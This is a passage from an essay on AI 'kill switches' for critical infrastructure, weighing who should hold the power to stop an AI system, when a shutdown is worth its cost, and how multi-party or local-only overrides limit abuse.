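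A utility that uses the AI system to run equipment also has to know what happens after the system is stopped. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and asks whether the supplier or its customer should be able to order one. A supplier that sees an AI system misbehaving at 30 customers may want to stop it everywhere, even though one of those customers may be using it to balance a grid during a heatwave. Whether that customer can stop it safely depends on having the fallback to ordinary automation or manual control that the security agencies recommended in December 2025.

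### Who may hold the override

Anyone who can stop a system can also abuse that power. SpaceX's ability to disconnect a Starlink terminal is a safeguard when a Russian unit is using it, but it could also be used against a Ukrainian unit in the middle of an operation, possibly with the same command. An override that reaches every site therefore concentrates control further, even if it can only switch things off.

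The cost of a mistaken stop affects who should hold it. Let p be the chance that a system has become dangerous, H the harm it will do if nobody stops it, and C the cost of stopping it by mistake. A stop that prevents all the harm is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a mistaken shutdown costs $50 million and failing to shut down when necessary costs $1 billion. Stopping the system is then worthwhile once the probability that a shutdown is needed reaches about 5%. A company that pays the full cost of a mistaken shutdown but only a tenth of the harm from a missed one would wait until that probability reached 33%. This is an argument against giving the override only to the owner. But an official who is blamed for any disaster and pays nothing for a shutdown will stop the system too often.

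The people nearest to the harm can usually see it directly and have good reason to act, but they see only their own part of the system. A firefighter should be able to move one robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. Letting every firefighter halt the whole fleet would be much riskier, because one stolen password could then stop thousands of cars, and some of those could block other ambulances.

Owners can require more people to authorise overrides that have wider effects. A substation crew could take local control of its own station without anyone's approval. A shutdown that affects half a city could require authorisation from people in several organisations. In an emergency, one of them might be allowed to act at once, provided the shutdown expires after an hour unless the others renew it. This limits how long one dishonest person could keep the power off, but a hospital without a generator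 could suffer most of the harm within that hour.

For equipment with no safe resting position, such as a breaker, "stop" may be the wrong override command. An override that only blocks remote commands, and leaves the equipment running on its local settings, gives its holder much less power to abuse. In Ukraine, it would have kept an intruder from opening more breakers without itself cutting off any customers. But it would also lock out a legitimate control centre that needed to shed load quickly, so the utility would need crews close enough to take over by hand.
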